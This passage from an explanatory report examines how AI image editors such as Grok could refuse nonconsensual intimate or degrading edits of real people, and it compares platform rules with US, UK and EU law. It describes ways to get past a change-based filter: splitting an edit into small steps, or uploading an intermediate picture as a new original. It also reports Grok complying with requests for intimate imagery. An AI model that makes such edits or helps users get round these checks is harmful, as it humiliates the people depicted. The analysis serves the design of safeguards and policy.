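where d is the largest increase the company is willing to allow. The following scores are invented.

| Edit without consent | s(x) | s(y) | Level rule, t = 0.6 | Level rule, t = 0.3 | Change rule, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background behind a competitive swimmer | 0.40 | 0.40 | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
| Yearbook photo changed to show swimwear | 0.05 | 0.40 | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
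| Office photo changed to show nudity | 0.05 | 0.95 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

No value of t can separate the swimmer from the student, because both finished pictures score 0.40. The change rule separates them easily.

Users can get around the change rule by editing gradually. Four edits that each add 0.15 to the score would all pass, although together they add 0.60. Fontana and colleagues found that users often worked in small steps, so they recommend that platforms judge the whole conversation. A service could compare each result with the first photo instead of the latest one, but a user could get around that by saving an intermediate picture and uploading it as a new original.

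The study also gives a rough idea of how accurate a combined test could be. Fontana and colleagues gave the text and images of each conversation to Qwen3.5, an openly available model, which flagged 2,643 conversations. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them. If X had used the model to block pictures before they were posted, it would have stopped those 1,526 and wrongly blocked 1,117 others, about 2.3% of the harmless image conversations.

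It is less clear how many cases the model missed. Its recall was about 98% on a validation sample of 200 conversations, but conversations the model had flagged made up half of that sample and only 5% of the full collection. The recall figure seems to reflect one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. At that rate, the model would have missed about 470 cases in the full collection and its recall would be closer to three quarters, although one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

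Three people labeled the sample and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.73 on whether the user had requested intimate imagery and 0.74 on whether Grok had complied. Kharlapenko and colleagues had measured a kappa of only 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity. The images and instructions differed, but labelers may agree more easily about a particular change to a particular person than about how explicit a picture is.

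### Fake paparazzi photos

A combined rule limited to sexual content would miss other ways of humiliating someone with an edited photo. In November 2026, *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described large numbers of altered celebrity photos on X. Users had made singers look dangerously thin, added a pregnancy and a bottle of liquor to a picture of a model, and shown actors embracing people other than their partners. One user added a cigarette to a picture of a celebrity's 14-year-old daughter. Most of the accounts were verified, so they could earn money from X when a post went viral.

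Harrison Dupré does not say which tools made these pictures. Most of each picture was real, which made the fakes more convincing. Making someone thinner is an ordinary edit, and much of the harm came from captions that blamed the change on illness or a breakup. An image generator would usually not receive those captions.

A list of names would work better here than against the undressing requests, because the targets were celebrities. It would block these edits even though nobody had anticipated fake pregnancies as a category of harm. But it would not protect a private woman whose former partner made a similar picture to suggest that she drank while pregnant.

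A broader combined rule could prohibit realistic changes to a real person's body or behavior without their consent, whether or not the changes are sexual. OpenAI's ban on using a person's likeness in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic is similar. A company adopting the broader rule would still have to allow routine retouching, so it would need to decide when slimming someone's waist misrepresents their health.

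### How the laws draw the line

Legislators have faced the same choices, and the main laws on sexual deepfakes all apply based on what a picture shows, not on whether the person in it is on a protected list.

The US Take It Down Act, signed on May 19, 2025, applies to an AI image only if it is a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". The image generally has to show exposed intimate parts or sexual conduct, so most bikini edits are not covered. The act targets publication, so making an image and keeping it private is not a crime under it.

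The act's 48-hour deadline for removals has been enforceable since May 19, 2026. An earlier experiment on X, which Fontana and colleagues cite, shows why the deadline could matter. Researchers reported some images as nonconsensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X promptly removed the images reported for copyright, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as nonconsensual nudity.

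The law in England and Wales applies earlier. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it has been a crime since February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. A picture can count as intimate if only underwear covers the person's breasts, buttocks or genitals. This definition is broader than the American one, although it is less clear how courts will treat swimwear. In January 2026, the British government said it would also use its Crime and Policing Bill to ban tools designed to undress people in images.

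The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act. Both have applied since December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The first covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, and it requires no identifiable victim and makes no exception for consent.

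| Law | What it prohibits | What it depends on | Realistic bikini edit of an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing the image | A person and a kind of content | Usually not covered |
| Data (Use and Access) Act, England and Wales | Making or requesting the image | A person and a kind of content | Uncertain |
| EU ban on intimate deepfakes | Offering or using the AI system | A tool, defined by a person and a kind of content | Not covered |
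| EU ban on child abuse material | Offering or using the AI system | A tool, defined by content alone | Does not apply to adults |

The EU bans cover more than apps sold for undressing people. A company also breaks the law if prohibited images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and it lacks adequate safeguards. xAI would therefore have to show that Grok's safeguards reliably prevented the abuse, and calling Grok a neutral tool would not be enough. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

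The ban on intimate deepfakes does not cover edits to an existing intimate picture that neither increase the exposure nor alter the sexual activity, so a user may adjust the brightness of a nude photo. The regulation also excludes partially nude pictures in which intimate parts stay covered. Much of what Grok produced in January was of this kind and would be legal under the ban even if the person in the picture had objected.

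There is a reasonable case for such a narrow definition. A criminal or regulatory ban has to be predictable, and a law against degrading pictures could also cover satire, fashion and art. A company can refuse more than the law requires, because a mistaken refusal harms a user much less than a fine or a prison sentence.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban, because the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks from Grok. She considers enforcement the greater problem. Fontana and colleagues cite early evidence from the US, where a study found that new regulation had not reduced activity on three forums for sexual deepfakes.

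Open models are another obstacle. Cui and colleagues attributed about two thirds of the videos they found to Wan, an open video model, and more than 40% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family. People run these models on their own computers, often with add-ons that depict real people. The EU ban covers a developer whose model produces prohibited images "without requiring significant technical modification", so regulators will have to decide whether installing a small add-on file counts as a significant modification.
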